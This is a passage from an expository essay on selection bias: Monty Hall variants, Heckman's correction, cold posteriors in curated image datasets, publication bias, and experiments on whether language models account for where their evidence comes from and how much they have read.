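The answer depends on the host's rule, even if the contestant sees the same thing. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe a host who opens door 2 or door 3 at random and might have revealed the car. If this host reveals a goat, each remaining door has a 1/2 probability of hiding the car. Yudkowsky describes a host who opens a door only when the contestant has picked the car, so switching always loses. Fallis and Lewis found that many textbooks and educational videos reach the right answer to the standard puzzle with arguments that fail on small variations like these, because they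 leave out how likely the host's action was under each hypothesis.

### When an analyst can skip the full space

Conditioning in the naive space is much easier, and it is correct under a condition called coarsening at random. A message such as "the car is behind door 1 or door 2" is coarse because it fits more than one possibility. Coarsening at random requires the chance of receiving any given message to be the same under every possibility that fits it. "Missing at random" is the special case where the analyst gets either the exact value or no information.

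In the Monty Hall puzzle, coarsening at random cannot hold for both messages. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, so the condition requires him always to open door 3 when the car is behind door 1 too. But he would then open door 2 only if the car is behind door 3, which violates the condition for that message. Grünwald and Halpern prove that when there are two possible messages and they overlap, the condition fails unless the overlap has a probability of 0 or 1. The condition is guaranteed to hold only when no two messages overlap. With three or more overlapping messages, it can hold only in special arrangements.

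Overlapping messages are common in text. Suppose a trial measures pain and sleep, and three outcomes are equally likely: the drug improves both, only pain, or only sleep. The press office announces one improvement per trial. A reader who learns that the drug reduced pain might conclude that there is a 50% chance it also improved sleep. This is the Monty Hall puzzle again, with "both" in place of door 1. If the press office picks at random when both measures improve, the correct probability is one third. If it always announces pain in that case, 50% is correct after an announcement about pain, but an announcement about sleep means that pain did not improve.

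Coarsening at random holds when someone picks the question before knowing the answer. For example, a regulator that audits randomly chosen trials and publishes whatever it finds meets the condition. As with data missing at random, an analyst cannot confirm from the messages alone that a source works this way. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of messages is compatible with coarsening at random, though sometimes only if the analyst assigns zero probability to events that clearly could happen.

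Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that the full space has its own difficulty. The host's rule is part of the game, but most people do not know the rules press offices follow. Sometimes they could not even list the other things a source might have said.

### Two equations for one sample

Economists meet selection when they study wages, because they can observe a wage only for someone who has a job. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became a famous journal article in 1979, models the wage and the decision to work together:

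wage = *a* · *x* + *u*

inclination to work = *b* · *z* + *v*

A wage appears in the data only if the inclination to work is above zero. The variable *x* stands for things that affect wages, such as schooling, and *z* for things that affect whether someone works, such as having young children. The errors *u* and *v* stand for everything unmeasured. If ambition raises both *u* and *v*, they are correlated, and workers earn more on average than otherwise similar people who stay at home would earn if they worked.

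Heckman assumes that the two errors jointly follow a bell curve. If *v* has a standard deviation of 1, the average wage among workers with given *x* and *z* is

*a* · *x* + ρσ × λ(*b* · *z*),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors, σ is the standard deviation of *u*, and λ(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t* divided by the area to the left of *t*. The value of λ is about 0.05 for someone with a 98% chance of working and 0.80 for someone with a 50% chance. Selection therefore distorts the wages of unlikely workers most.

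The analyst first uses data on workers and non-workers to estimate each person's chance of working, which gives a value of λ for every worker. The analyst then fits the wage equation with λ as an additional variable. Its coefficient estimates ρσ, and if ρσ is zero, selection does not bias the wage equation. Leaving λ out can produce spurious results. For example, having children can appear to affect a woman's wage when it affects only whether she works. In a 1967 survey of American women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found evidence of selection bias in estimates of how much women worked, but little in estimates of their hourly wages.

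A variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome can identify this model. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. For drug trials, the variable might be a law that forces sponsors in one country to publish, since such a law changes what appears in print but not whether drugs work. The assumed bell curve can also identify the model. If *x* and *z* contain the same variables, only the curvature of λ distinguishes that term from the rest of the wage equation.

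Relying on curvature alone is risky. *Is the Magic Still There?* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used Heckman's method, often to study prison sentences, whose length researchers observe only for offenders who go to prison. Only four cases had an exclusion restriction that might be valid. Without one, λ can be so strongly correlated with the other variables that the standard errors become very large. *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) surveyed simulation studies and recommended checking for such correlations before choosing an estimator. Bushway and colleagues also quote the econometrician G. S. Maddala's 1985 warning that the results are "sensitive to distributional assumptions". An analyst who has no exclusion restriction can at least make the assumption about ρ visible by fixing ρ at several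 values and reporting how much the answer changes.

A more basic obstacle is that the method's first step, estimating each case's chance of selection, is impossible with web text, because a web corpus has no entries for the reports that nobody published. Heckman calls such a sample "truncated". He calls a sample "censored" if the data do allow the estimate, as the wage survey's do because they include women without jobs.

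### Image classifiers and unanimous labels

Accounting for how training data was selected can make a model more confident. Aitchison (2020) gets this result in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* by including the selection of training images in a neural network's likelihood.

The theory is about Bayesian neural networks. Ordinary training finds one set of values for a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over many possible sets, called the posterior, which combines a prior with the likelihood of the training data. Researchers had noticed that these networks predict better if one sharpens the posterior by raising it to the power 1/*T*, with a "temperature" *T* below 1. The result, called a cold posterior, implies more certainty than Bayes' rule allows. If the prior and the likelihood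 were both right, sharpening should make predictions worse.

Aitchison's explanation is that the likelihood is wrong because it ignores how people assemble image collections. The instructions for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, told labellers that including a bad picture was worse than leaving out a good one. The makers of ImageNet, a larger collection, required several labellers to agree. Aitchison simplifies this into the following process:

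1. Someone draws an image *x* at random from all the images available.
2. *S* people label it independently. Each gives the label *y* with probability p(*y* | *x*, θ), where θ stands for the network's weights.
3. If all *S* labels agree, the image enters the dataset with that label. Otherwise the dataset's makers discard it.

The probability that an image enters with label *y* is then

p(*y* | *x*, θ) × p(*y* | *x*, θ) × … = p(*y* | *x*, θ)^*S*.

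Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplier, so each image counts *S* times as much as under the usual likelihood. This is the same as setting the temperature to 1/*S*, except that the temperature also affects the prior.

Suppose one set of weights gives a picture a 90% chance of being labelled "cat" and another gives it 60%. A single "cat" label favours the first set by 1.5 to 1. If seven people had to agree on the label before the picture could enter the dataset, the same recorded label favours the first set by 1.5⁷ to 1, or about 17 to 1. The dataset shows only one label, but anyone who knows the selection rule can infer the other six. Knowing the rule therefore strengthens the evidence here, whereas in the drug example it weakens the published evidence because sponsors withheld results that pointed the other way.

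The calculation is still missing the discarded images. Each of them also says something about the weights, namely that at least two labellers disagreed. Since nobody knows what the image was, its contribution to the likelihood is an average over everything it could have been:

∫ P(*x*) × [1 − Σ p(*y* | *x*, θ)^*S*] d*x*,

where P(*x*) is the distribution of images before selection and the sum runs over the possible labels. A network that is certain about every image makes this integral close to zero. Including it would therefore penalise overconfidence. But nobody can compute the integral, because that requires knowing what the whole pool of images looked like, and researchers usually do not have even a sample of it. The usual practice of sharpening the posterior simply leaves this part out, so Aitchison expects the best temperature to be near 1/*S* but not exactly equal to it.

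Aitchison's simulations with artificial data show when the sharpening helps. When the model was given the ambiguous cases and used the full likelihood, ordinary Bayesian inference, with a temperature of 1, worked best. When the model trained only on unanimous cases but the test included ambiguous ones, the best temperature was still about 1. Temperatures well below 1 helped only when both the training and the test data excluded the ambiguous cases. The additional confidence is therefore appropriate for the kind of picture that curators keep, but not for unfiltered pictures such as those from a street camera.

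### Tests of the curation theory

Aitchison's most direct test with real images used Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which about 50 volunteers classified each picture of a galaxy. Astronomers had chosen the pictures by criteria such as brightness, not by how easy they were to classify. Aitchison made a curated set from the 12,500 pictures with the most agreement among volunteers, keeping the balance between categories, and an uncurated set from 12,500 random pictures. Each set had 2,500 training and 10,000 test images. Lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about three on the curated set, but by only about 20% on the uncurated set.

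For a second test, Aitchison used CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. If a cold posterior makes up for labels missing from the dataset, it should stop helping once the network is trained on all of them. Lowering the temperature helped a great deal with one label per image but made little difference with about 50. Aitchison also replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, and the benefit of low temperatures shrank and eventually reversed.

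Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found a problem for the theory. They trained Bayesian networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Both datasets are curated, yet a temperature of 1 was close to the best for each. Low temperatures helped when they added data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of each image. Two other groups had reported in 2021 that the benefit disappears without augmentation. One of them, led by Pavel Izmailov, used a much more exact inference method that needed hundreds of specialised chips.

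Noci and colleagues then produced the effect without augmentation in two experiments. In the first, copies of a trained network acted as labellers, and the dataset included only images on which all the copies agreed. Low temperatures helped when this rule applied to both the training and test images, but not when it applied only to the training images, which agrees with Aitchison's simulations. In the second, they trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 4,096 to 32,768 images, and low temperatures helped more with the smaller subsets. Aitchison's theory does not predict this, since a random subset is as curated as the whole dataset. A poor prior would explain it, because the prior has more influence when there is less data.

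The prior might also explain the CIFAR-10H result. Fifty labels per image make the data count fifty times as much relative to the prior, whether or not anyone curated the images. The Galaxy Zoo comparison is harder to explain this way, because both sets were the same size and Aitchison used rotated copies of the pictures in both. But in that comparison, as in the experiment with artificial labellers, the researchers strictly curated the data themselves.

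This evidence leaves curation as one of several possible causes of the effect. Noci and colleagues conclude that cold posteriors in practice are unlikely to have a single cause, and Aitchison also wrote that inaccurate inference and other modelling errors could contribute. The disagreement is about how much curation matters for ordinary benchmarks, and the direct test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN showed no sign that it matters by itself. Whatever the answer, the power of *S* in the likelihood is correct for a dataset that really was built by requiring unanimous labels.

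### What web text would require

A similar likelihood for a web corpus would need a function *g*(*d*), the chance that a document *d* gets through every step of selection. If p(*d* | θ) is the probability of the document before selection, its probability within the corpus is

p(*d* | θ) × *g*(*d*) / Σ p(*d*′ | θ) *g*(*d*′),

where the sum runs over all documents that could exist. The sum has the same role as Aitchison's integral, since it depends on documents that never reached the corpus.

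Much of this is feasible for filters that developers run themselves. A filter is a program, so a developer can apply it to any document. Developers can also sample the rejected pages, if they have kept them, to see what the filter removes. Aitchison had no such sample for CIFAR-10. Outsiders can do less, because few developers publish their filters in as much detail as the Olmo 3 report does. Without the program or the rejected pages, a researcher would have to guess *g*, and experience with Heckman's model suggests that the guess could determine the answer.

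The earlier steps of selection are even harder to model. A sponsor, rather than a program, decides whether to write up a failed trial, and a developer can't sample reports that were never written. The chance of inclusion at that point depends on what happened in the trial, whereas a filter's decision depends only on the text. Even if a developer reversed every filter perfectly, the result would be a model of everything on the crawled web, which is a larger population than the corpus but still consists of documents rather than trials. Connecting documents to trials would take another equation, giving the chance that a trial with a certain result leads to a certain kind of report. A standard language model has no separate parameters for how often drugs work and how often sponsors publish, so training can't fit that equation.

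Developers also could not correct the whole corpus with a single temperature, because it would be wrong for some of the text. An encyclopedia sentence that several editors checked is like a picture with unanimous labels, so a reader who knows about the checks should be more confident in it. A company's press release is more like the published trials, and knowing how it came about should make a reader less confident.

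### Updating when the mechanism is unknown

If nobody can specify the selection mechanism, an analyst can still look for probabilities that do reasonably well whatever the mechanism is. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a fair die. Someone rolls it in secret and truthfully announces either "it is 1, 2, 3 or 4" or "it is 3, 4, 5 or 6". If the roll is a 3 or a 4, both statements are true and the speaker can choose either. The listener hears "1, 2, 3 or 4".

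Conditioning in the naive space gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. If the speaker tosses a coin whenever both statements are true, the correct probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. The correct probabilities depend on how the speaker chooses between true statements, which the listener does not know.

van Ommen and colleagues treat the problem as a game. The speaker chooses the rule that makes the listener's predictions as bad as possible, and the listener chooses the probabilities that limit the damage. If −log *p* measures the loss, as it does in pretraining, the best answer for the listener is again 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Its expected loss is about 1.33 whatever rule the speaker follows. The naive answer has an expected loss of about 1.39, also whatever the rule, so in this example it is always worse. For Monty Hall, the same approach gives 1/3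 and 2/3 without assuming that the host chooses at random.

The solution for this loss gives each outcome the same probability under every message that fits it, a condition van Ommen and colleagues call reverse coarsening at random. In the die example, a 3 has a probability of 1/6 whichever announcement the listener hears. For some sets of messages, the best probabilities depend on how one measures the loss.

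Few real sources try to be as uninformative as possible. Van Ommen and colleagues mention newspapers that want to sell copies and companies that want to look good. A listener who understands those motives can do better than the cautious estimate, which assumes the worst case. Suppose 18% of trials succeed and a registered trial has no published result. The least helpful sponsor would never publish anything, so the missing result would carry no information and the cautious estimate would stay at 18%. In world B, where sponsors hide failures much more often than successes, only 10% of unpublished trials succeed. The cautious estimate is therefore too high, though much closer than the 90% success rate in the published record.

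But the method takes the 18% as given. The game begins with a known probability for each outcome and a complete list of possible messages, and the published reports do not supply those probabilities. An analyst would need to get them from another source, such as a regulator's files or a random sample of trials, before robust updating could help.

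## Whether a model can correct for selection it has read about

The training text may already include the information about selection that robust updating needs, such as the regulator's files. Besides trial reports, a web corpus contains trial registries, census tables and papers in which researchers traced what happened to unpublished studies. These sources describe some of the corpus's gaps, and a model that has read them might use that information to correct for the gaps.

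Worlds A and B share the same 100 published reports. Suppose an auditor in each world goes through the sponsors' records and posts the findings online. In world A the auditor writes that sponsors publish 10% of their successes, and in world B that they publish 50%. The two corpora now differ by one document, which is enough to recover the true success rate, 90% in world A and 18% in world B. The auditor's figure comes from the sponsors' records, and the published reports themselves still contain no information about how they were selected.

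Pretraining doesn't particularly encourage a model to combine the auditor's figure with the reports. A model can learn to predict success 90% of the time when it continues a trial report, and to repeat the auditor's figure when it continues a text about sponsors, without using the figure to correct the prediction. The correction is most likely to appear when the model reasons its way to an answer, such as a stated confidence.

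The argument therefore works only if the corpus describes the selection well enough, a reader with such a description can correct for it, and a language model does so. Researchers have examined these assumptions separately, and much of the relevant work is about human readers.

### Readers who can discount for publication bias

The philosophers Heesen and Bright (2025) argue in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* that a well-informed reader can correct for selection. They do not discuss language models. Their reader is a scientist who uses Bayes' rule, knows that journals publish only statistically significant results, and wants to learn the size of an effect.

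In the main example, several teams measure the same effect, and each team's estimate follows a bell curve around the true value. Journals publish an estimate only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is one standard error, about 17% of the estimates will meet this threshold, and those will average about 2.45 standard errors. A naive reader who treats the published estimates as random draws becomes more and more certain that the effect is about two and a half times its real size.

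The informed reader uses a different likelihood. If *y* is a published estimate and μ is a possible value of the effect, both in standard errors, then

p(*y* | μ, published) = p(*y* | μ) / P(an estimate is significant | μ).

The denominator is 5% if the effect is zero and about 98% if it is four standard errors. Dividing by it shifts belief towards small effects, because they produce significant results less often. With enough published estimates, this reader's beliefs converge on the true value.

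Heesen and Bright add that a reader who doesn't know the journals' rule in advance, but starts out open to the possibility of publication bias, can learn how strong it is from the published effect sizes. This is possible because the results are numbers that the reader assumes follow a bell curve. With a true effect of one standard error, about 83% of estimates should fall between −1.96 and 1.96, but the journals contain none in that range. In the example of the two worlds, the published reports revealed nothing about the sponsors because each drug report records only a success or a failure, so there is no curve in which a gap could show. Heesen and Bright expect their result to hold in typical cases with fairly simple statistical models. The correction depends heavily on the assumed curve, as it does in Heckman's wage model when there is no exclusion restriction.

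Most people who use research are less well informed than this scientist. Heesen and Bright use the term "go-betweens" for journalists, civil servants, consultants and lobbyists, who pass scientific results on to everyone else, and expect most of them to read the literature more or less naively. Telling them that publication bias exists would not be enough, since they would still lack the tacit knowledge that comes from working in a field. Heesen and Bright therefore argue for policies such as preregistration, in which researchers publicly describe a study before carrying it out. This would let readers see which studies are missing even if they could not work it out themselves.

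Heesen and Bright suggest that a scientist might know how publication works in her field because she has watched colleagues decide what to submit, and because she has read and understood the papers that measure publication bias. A language model hasn't watched colleagues make these decisions, but it may have read more of those papers than any scientist. It also acts as a go-between when it explains research to the public. Heesen and Bright describe a continuum between the perfectly informed reader and the naive one, and a model could fall anywhere along it. Its position could vary by field, since researchers have studied publication bias far more in medicine and psychology than in most other subjects.

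### What silence can tell a reader

A trial registry makes gaps easy to find because it lists the trials whose results are missing. Most subjects have no such list, so a reader can only notice that nobody has mentioned something. In *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed the practice of treating such silence as evidence that a claim is false. Textbooks often treat arguments from a lack of evidence as fallacies, but people constantly rely on this reasoning and are often right to do so.

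In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty worldwide had fallen greatly over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. He was wrong, because the news he followed rarely covered the subject. But the same reasoning works for the Eiffel Tower, where someone who has heard nothing about a collapse can be confident that it is still standing.

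Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, summarise the five conditions that Goldberg sets for such beliefs:

- Some source covers the subject.
- The source would reliably find out about the fact and report it.
- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- The source has in fact reported nothing.
- The person would have noticed a report.

Bayes' rule turns these conditions into a number. Let *c* be the coverage, the chance that a fact of this kind would have reached the reader if it were true. Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 20% and the source never makes false reports. After silence, the probability is

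0.2 × (1 − *c*) / [0.2 × (1 − *c*) + 0.8].

Silence lowers the probability from 20% to about 1% if coverage is 95%, but only to about 18% if coverage is 10%. The friend in Goldberg's column reasoned as if coverage were high when it was low, which in this example would leave him at about 1% instead of 18%. A reader who thinks coverage is equally likely to be 95% or 10% should use the average, 52.5%, which gives about 11%. As in the Monty Hall puzzle, the right conclusion depends on what the source would have done if the facts had been different.

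These conditions are harder for a model to meet than for a newspaper reader. If an event happened shortly before the training data ends, reports of it may not have been written yet. The crawl also has to collect a report, the filters have to keep it, and training has to leave some usable trace of it. A model cannot search its training text, so it may treat a report it failed to retain as one that was never in the text. To draw sound conclusions from an absence of reports, it would need a fair estimate of how well its training covered the subject.

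### Gaps in the descriptions of the gaps

The texts that describe selection have also been selected. This complication was missing from the auditor example, where somebody checked the sponsors' records and put an accurate figure online.

Researchers can count missing trials in fields where a law or a journal requires registration. Missing experiments are hard to count when companies run them privately, so less is written about that gap, although it could be larger. A study that finds severe publication bias may also be easier to publish than one that finds little. Filters distort the record further, because a limit on tables like the one the Olmo 3 team used could remove a census report or a list of registered trials.

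Descriptions of coverage can also go out of date. Goldberg writes that many people still expect as much local news as they used to get, although the number of local outlets has fallen sharply. A model trained on decades of writing about newspapers could make the same mistake and infer too much from the lack of news about a town that no longer has a reporter.

Correction can still help when the model has the wrong factor. Suppose that in world B, the factor by which publication multiplies the odds of success is reported in the papers on publication bias as 9 instead of 41. A model that relied on those papers would estimate a success rate of 50%, which is 32 points too high, while the published rate is 72 points too high. If the reported factor were 150, the estimate would be about 6%, which is 12 points too low.

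Using a correction from the wrong field can cause as large an error as making no correction. For example, a model that applied world B's factor in world A would arrive at 18% instead of 90%. A model would therefore have to know how far journals' general tendency to favour positive results applies to the subject at hand.

### The case that models are blind to where their text came from

The psychologists Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) hold nearly the opposite view in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, which they have since revised. They argue that language models process the text they receive very well but have no means of judging how it came about. The term "metacognitive myopia" comes from Klaus Fiedler, who used it in 2012 to describe people as fairly accurate at using large amounts of information but "naïve and almost blind" about its history and validity. On this view,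 many human biases arise because people summarise the sample in front of them correctly but forget to ask where it came from, not because they are lazy or have limited brainpower.

Scholten and colleagues apply the idea to models and list five symptoms.

- *Neglect of source validity.* A model cannot fully disregard false or unreliable text, because everything it trains on adjusts its weights.
- *Susceptibility to repetition.* Repeating a statement makes the model more likely to produce it, even if the copies add no information. Scholten and colleagues compare this to Wittgenstein's image of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its story is true.
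- *Base rate neglect.* A model treats a conditional sample as if it were the whole. On programming forums, for example, people who know an answer post it and those who don't say nothing, so the model rarely sees "I don't know" as a reply to a hard question.
- *The lure of popularity.* A model asked to compare two things favours the one with more text about it.
- *Confusion between levels of aggregation.* A model applies a pattern that holds for a large group to its subgroups or to individuals, where the pattern may be reversed.

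Scholten and colleagues describe the last two as exploratory predictions that researchers have not yet tested extensively, and consider the other three comparatively well established.

The programming example is close to the problem of unpublished trials. The forum shows how often each answer appears among questions that got a reply, but a user who asks a model for help also needs to know how likely a question is to get one. If only one in ten questions of a certain kind gets a reply, and most of the replies are right, problems of that kind will look mostly solved to anyone who sees only the answered questions.

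Human experiments have found similar neglect of missing evidence. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), Benjamin Enke asked participants to estimate an average from selected information. A substantial share averaged only what they saw, and further tests suggested that for many of them the missing information never came to mind. Suppose the numbers are 40, 60, 80, 120, 140 and 160, and a source passes on only those above 100. Someone who averages the visible numbers gets 140, but the average of all six is 100. Enke also found that the mistake became more common as the calculation became more complex, which suggests that some people who neglect selection in a hard problem could allow for it in an easier one.

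The paper by Scholten and colleagues presents a theory with illustrations but no new experiments. Some of its examples are hypothetical, such as one in which a model ranks Leonardo da Vinci above Raphael because there is more text about Leonardo. One of the studies it cites, from 2017, used word embeddings, a much simpler technology than current models. It also cites a result that seems to favour the opposing view. Manvi and colleagues found in 2024 that models ranked places accurately on measures such as infant mortality and population density, although the same models gave poorer regions unfairly low ratings for traits such as intelligence and morality. Statistics on infant mortality are published for most countries, but there are none for morality, so the models may have done well only where their training data contained a correction.

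As a remedy, Scholten and colleagues suggest that a model could check its evidence in hidden reasoning before replying. Many current models already reason before they answer. The proposal therefore also narrows the disagreement, which is now partly about whether such reasoning includes the origin of the evidence without a reminder. Experiments can test this.

### Selection bias in a table of patients

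Berkson's paradox is a standard example of selection that creates a false pattern. Suppose two diseases each affect 10% of people, independently, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have both diseases, 90 have only the first and 90 have only the second. Among the 190 patients, the second disease affects 10% of those with the first and all of those without it. A doctor who looked only at patients might conclude that one disease protects against the other.

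*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes this paradox among the 15 challenges in its CausalPitfalls benchmark. Each challenge has five simulated datasets of more than 500 cases. In the hospital example, the model was given data on who had each disease and who was in hospital. To get full marks, it had to explain that both diseases lead to admission, state that the diseases are independent in the population, propose a valid correction (such as weighting each patient by the inverse of the chance of admission), and conclude that there is no real association between them.

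On problems involving selection, ten models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 10.8% of the available marks when they read the data directly and 17.3% when they could write code and see its output. The best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 36% without code and 48% with it. None of the others scored above 16% without code. The same ten models did much better on Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses once the data are divided into groups. They averaged 30.6% on it without code.

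The benchmark also varied the number of hints. The easiest version of a question names the problem or the variable to adjust for, and the hardest contains only an instruction to evaluate whether one thing causes another. From the easiest questions to the hardest, o4-mini's average over all 15 challenges fell from 60.7% to 17.8% without code and from 56.7% to 32.8% with code. Du and colleagues did not report this breakdown for Berkson's paradox alone, but in general, models have much more knowledge of statistical traps than they apply unprompted.

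The drop probably overstates this difference. Some easy questions explicitly asked for things that earn marks, such as a measure of uncertainty, and the hard ones did not. A model that reached the right conclusion in two sentences would have lost marks for leaving out the method. Another model did the grading, though its marks were close to those of three statistics students on a sample of 150 answers. The larger limitation is that far stronger models have come out since.

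Du and colleagues also found that background knowledge can mislead models. They gave three models simulated data about a drink that they called either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name, regardless of what the data showed. The third view depends on models using outside knowledge to correct for misleading data, but these two relied on an irrelevant association even though the data were sound.

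### Counting the same evidence several times

Selection also affects how often a result appears, so a reader should not count a thousand articles about one trial as a thousand trials. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested whether models avoid this double counting within a prompt.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave models evidence on both sides of a disputed question and measured which answer they favoured. In one comparison, they presented the same 160 words from a single document, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words each. Splitting the text increased its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. In the reverse comparison, they merged passages from four separate sources into one record, which reduced the passages' influence by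 9 to 32 points.

The main experiment used four small open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. To rule out an effect of formatting, Liu and colleagues repeated it with six slots and the same total length in every prompt, so that the prompts differed only in whether the words filled one slot or four. The effect kept the same direction in all 16 comparisons.

These models responded to how the evidence was divided into passages, but that was not obviously a mistake. Nothing in the prompts showed which passages came from the same document, and a careful person might also take four unlabelled records for four sources. The result matters because search tools often split pages into passages before a model sees them, so the way a page is split could affect how much weight it gets. It also shows how these models treat records when nobody explains where they came from.

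### When the prompt explains how the reports are related

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) supplied that explanation in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In each of their 2,976 test cases, a hidden fact is either 0 or 1, and two sources each produce three reports about it. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source. At a correlation of 1, the three reports always agree, so together they provide no more evidence than one, while at 0 they are independent despite sharing a source label.

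For example, suppose that 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start and all six reports say 1. If the reports are independent, the probability of 1 is 97.6%. If the three reports from each source are copies, there are only two pieces of evidence, and the probability is 77.5%. The prompt gave the correlation, the reliability and the rest of the process that generated the reports, so there was always an exact right answer.

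Given a plain prompt with no advice about double counting, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact probability in 2,974 and 2,975 of the 2,976 cases, respectively. They also correctly gave partial weight to reports that were related but not identical, which is harder than ignoring copies. If metacognitive myopia means that a model cannot take the origin of its evidence into account, these results are evidence against it in these two models.

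Other models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies nearly the weight of three independent reports. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave the copies the weight of 3.4 and 5.5 reports, respectively. GPT-6 Luna often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability.

Shao and colleagues then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. Developers often recommend such rules to prevent double counting. The table below gives each model's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the exact probability, in percentage points, when the reports were independent.

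| Model | Plain prompt | With the count-once instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.5 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 25 |

Following the instruction means discarding four of the six reports, which is a mistake if they are independent. The two best models followed it exactly and became much less accurate. Luna improved slightly, although it rarely followed the instruction. When the reports from each source were copies, the instruction was correct, and Haiku's typical error fell from about 18 points to 3. Telling a model to correct for dependence therefore helps if the model was failing to do so and the correction is the right size. A milder note, saying that copies add nothing but other reports from the same source might, did almost no harm but helped only a little.

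Opus and Sol were set to reason before answering, and Haiku and Luna were not, but they are also different models, so the comparison alone does not show that reasoning made the difference. A follow-up with Haiku is more informative. Its original prompt allowed it to write out its working. When Shao and colleagues told it not to show reasoning, its average reply shrank from 189 tokens to 15, and nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. They ran this check after the main experiment and treat it as exploratory, but it is the kind of result one would expect if Scholten and colleagues are right that models need a separate step to check their evidence.

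In another follow-up, Shao and colleagues withheld the correlation and two related figures, and instead described the dependence in words on a four-step scale. With the figures, Opus and Sol had been nearly exact in all 998 of these cases. Without them, Opus was within 0.1 points of the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435. No reader could reliably match that answer without the figures, so the drop is not a failure of reasoning. Both models still gave less weight to agreeing reports when the description implied more dependence. For instance, Opus treated three agreeing reports from a moderately dependent source as worth 1.86 independent ones (the exact value was 1.70).

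The models in these tests could see all six reports, and none had been withheld because of its content. Yudkowsky's coin example would directly test whether a model can correct for that kind of withholding. An experimenter could show a model the same three heads under each of the speaker's rules and check whether its answers changed as they should. The success of Opus and Sol makes it plausible that the best models would pass if the prompt stated the rule.

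A question about a new drug gives a model much less help. The user does not mention that sponsors hold back failed trials, and the published reports and the research on publication bias were in separate documents in the training data. To correct its answer, the model has to recall, unprompted, that publication bias exists and roughly how large it is in that field, then adjust the published figure.

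## Whether models know how much they have read about a subject

A model can correct for thin coverage only if it can detect it. Pretraining does not obviously teach this, and a model cannot search its training text to check whether there are three reports about a drug or three thousand. It might still learn roughly how many there are as a by-product of learning the text.

### Recalling every entry in a diary

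Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, built a test in which the amount a model should recall is known exactly. They invented between 1,000 and 64,000 people and generated one to eight diary entries for each. Each entry had a title, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", and one to eight lines of random details, such as "Time: Morning". They then fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on the entries, with each entry as a separate document, and asked the models to recall all of a person's entries in order. They counted an answer as correct only if it contained every entry, without errors or invented extras.

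No training document gave the total number of entries for the people in the test questions. A model that had memorised all five of Tom's entries could still fail by stopping after three or making up a sixth. Small models failed this way, recalling what looked like a random number of entries. Larger ones usually stopped in the right place. With 32,000 diarists, a 125-million-parameter OPT model answered 92% of the test questions correctly, while Flan-T5 Small, with 80 million parameters, answered 13% correctly. A model that remembered every entry perfectly but guessed how many there were would get 12.5%.

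The models had difficulty because they had to combine documents. When Prato and colleagues merged each person's entries into a single document, all the models did much better, and the Flan-T5 models were almost perfect. Real subjects are more like the harder version, since what the web contains about a drug is spread over many pages. However, the models did no worse on people with eight entries than on people with one.

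The experiment shows that a network can learn this skill, but not that commercial models have it. The largest models had about 3 billion parameters and were already old in 2025. The researchers trained the models on the diaries repeatedly, until they overfitted, and included the recall question with its answer for 90% of the diarists, so the models had thousands of practice examples of this task. Prato and colleagues write that a better experiment would place the documents in the pretraining corpus of a much larger model, which they could not afford.

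Even a perfect score would measure only a model's knowledge of its training text. If Tom had written eight entries and only three were in the training data, a successful model would recall those three and stop.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It tested 32 models, without search tools, on obscure facts for which the sources document more than one answer. The three strongest models failed to recall any documented answer for only 2.2% to 2.7% of the facts. The best open model with more than a trillion parameters, however, recalled every documented answer for only 52% of the facts, and open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5%. A user who gets one answer from such a model may have no sign that others exist.

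### Rare facts are often stored but hard to recall

Models answer questions about obscure things less accurately. Two 2023 studies, by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues, found that accuracy rose with how often the relevant facts appeared in text. The usual explanation was that models had not memorised facts that appeared only a few times in their training data.

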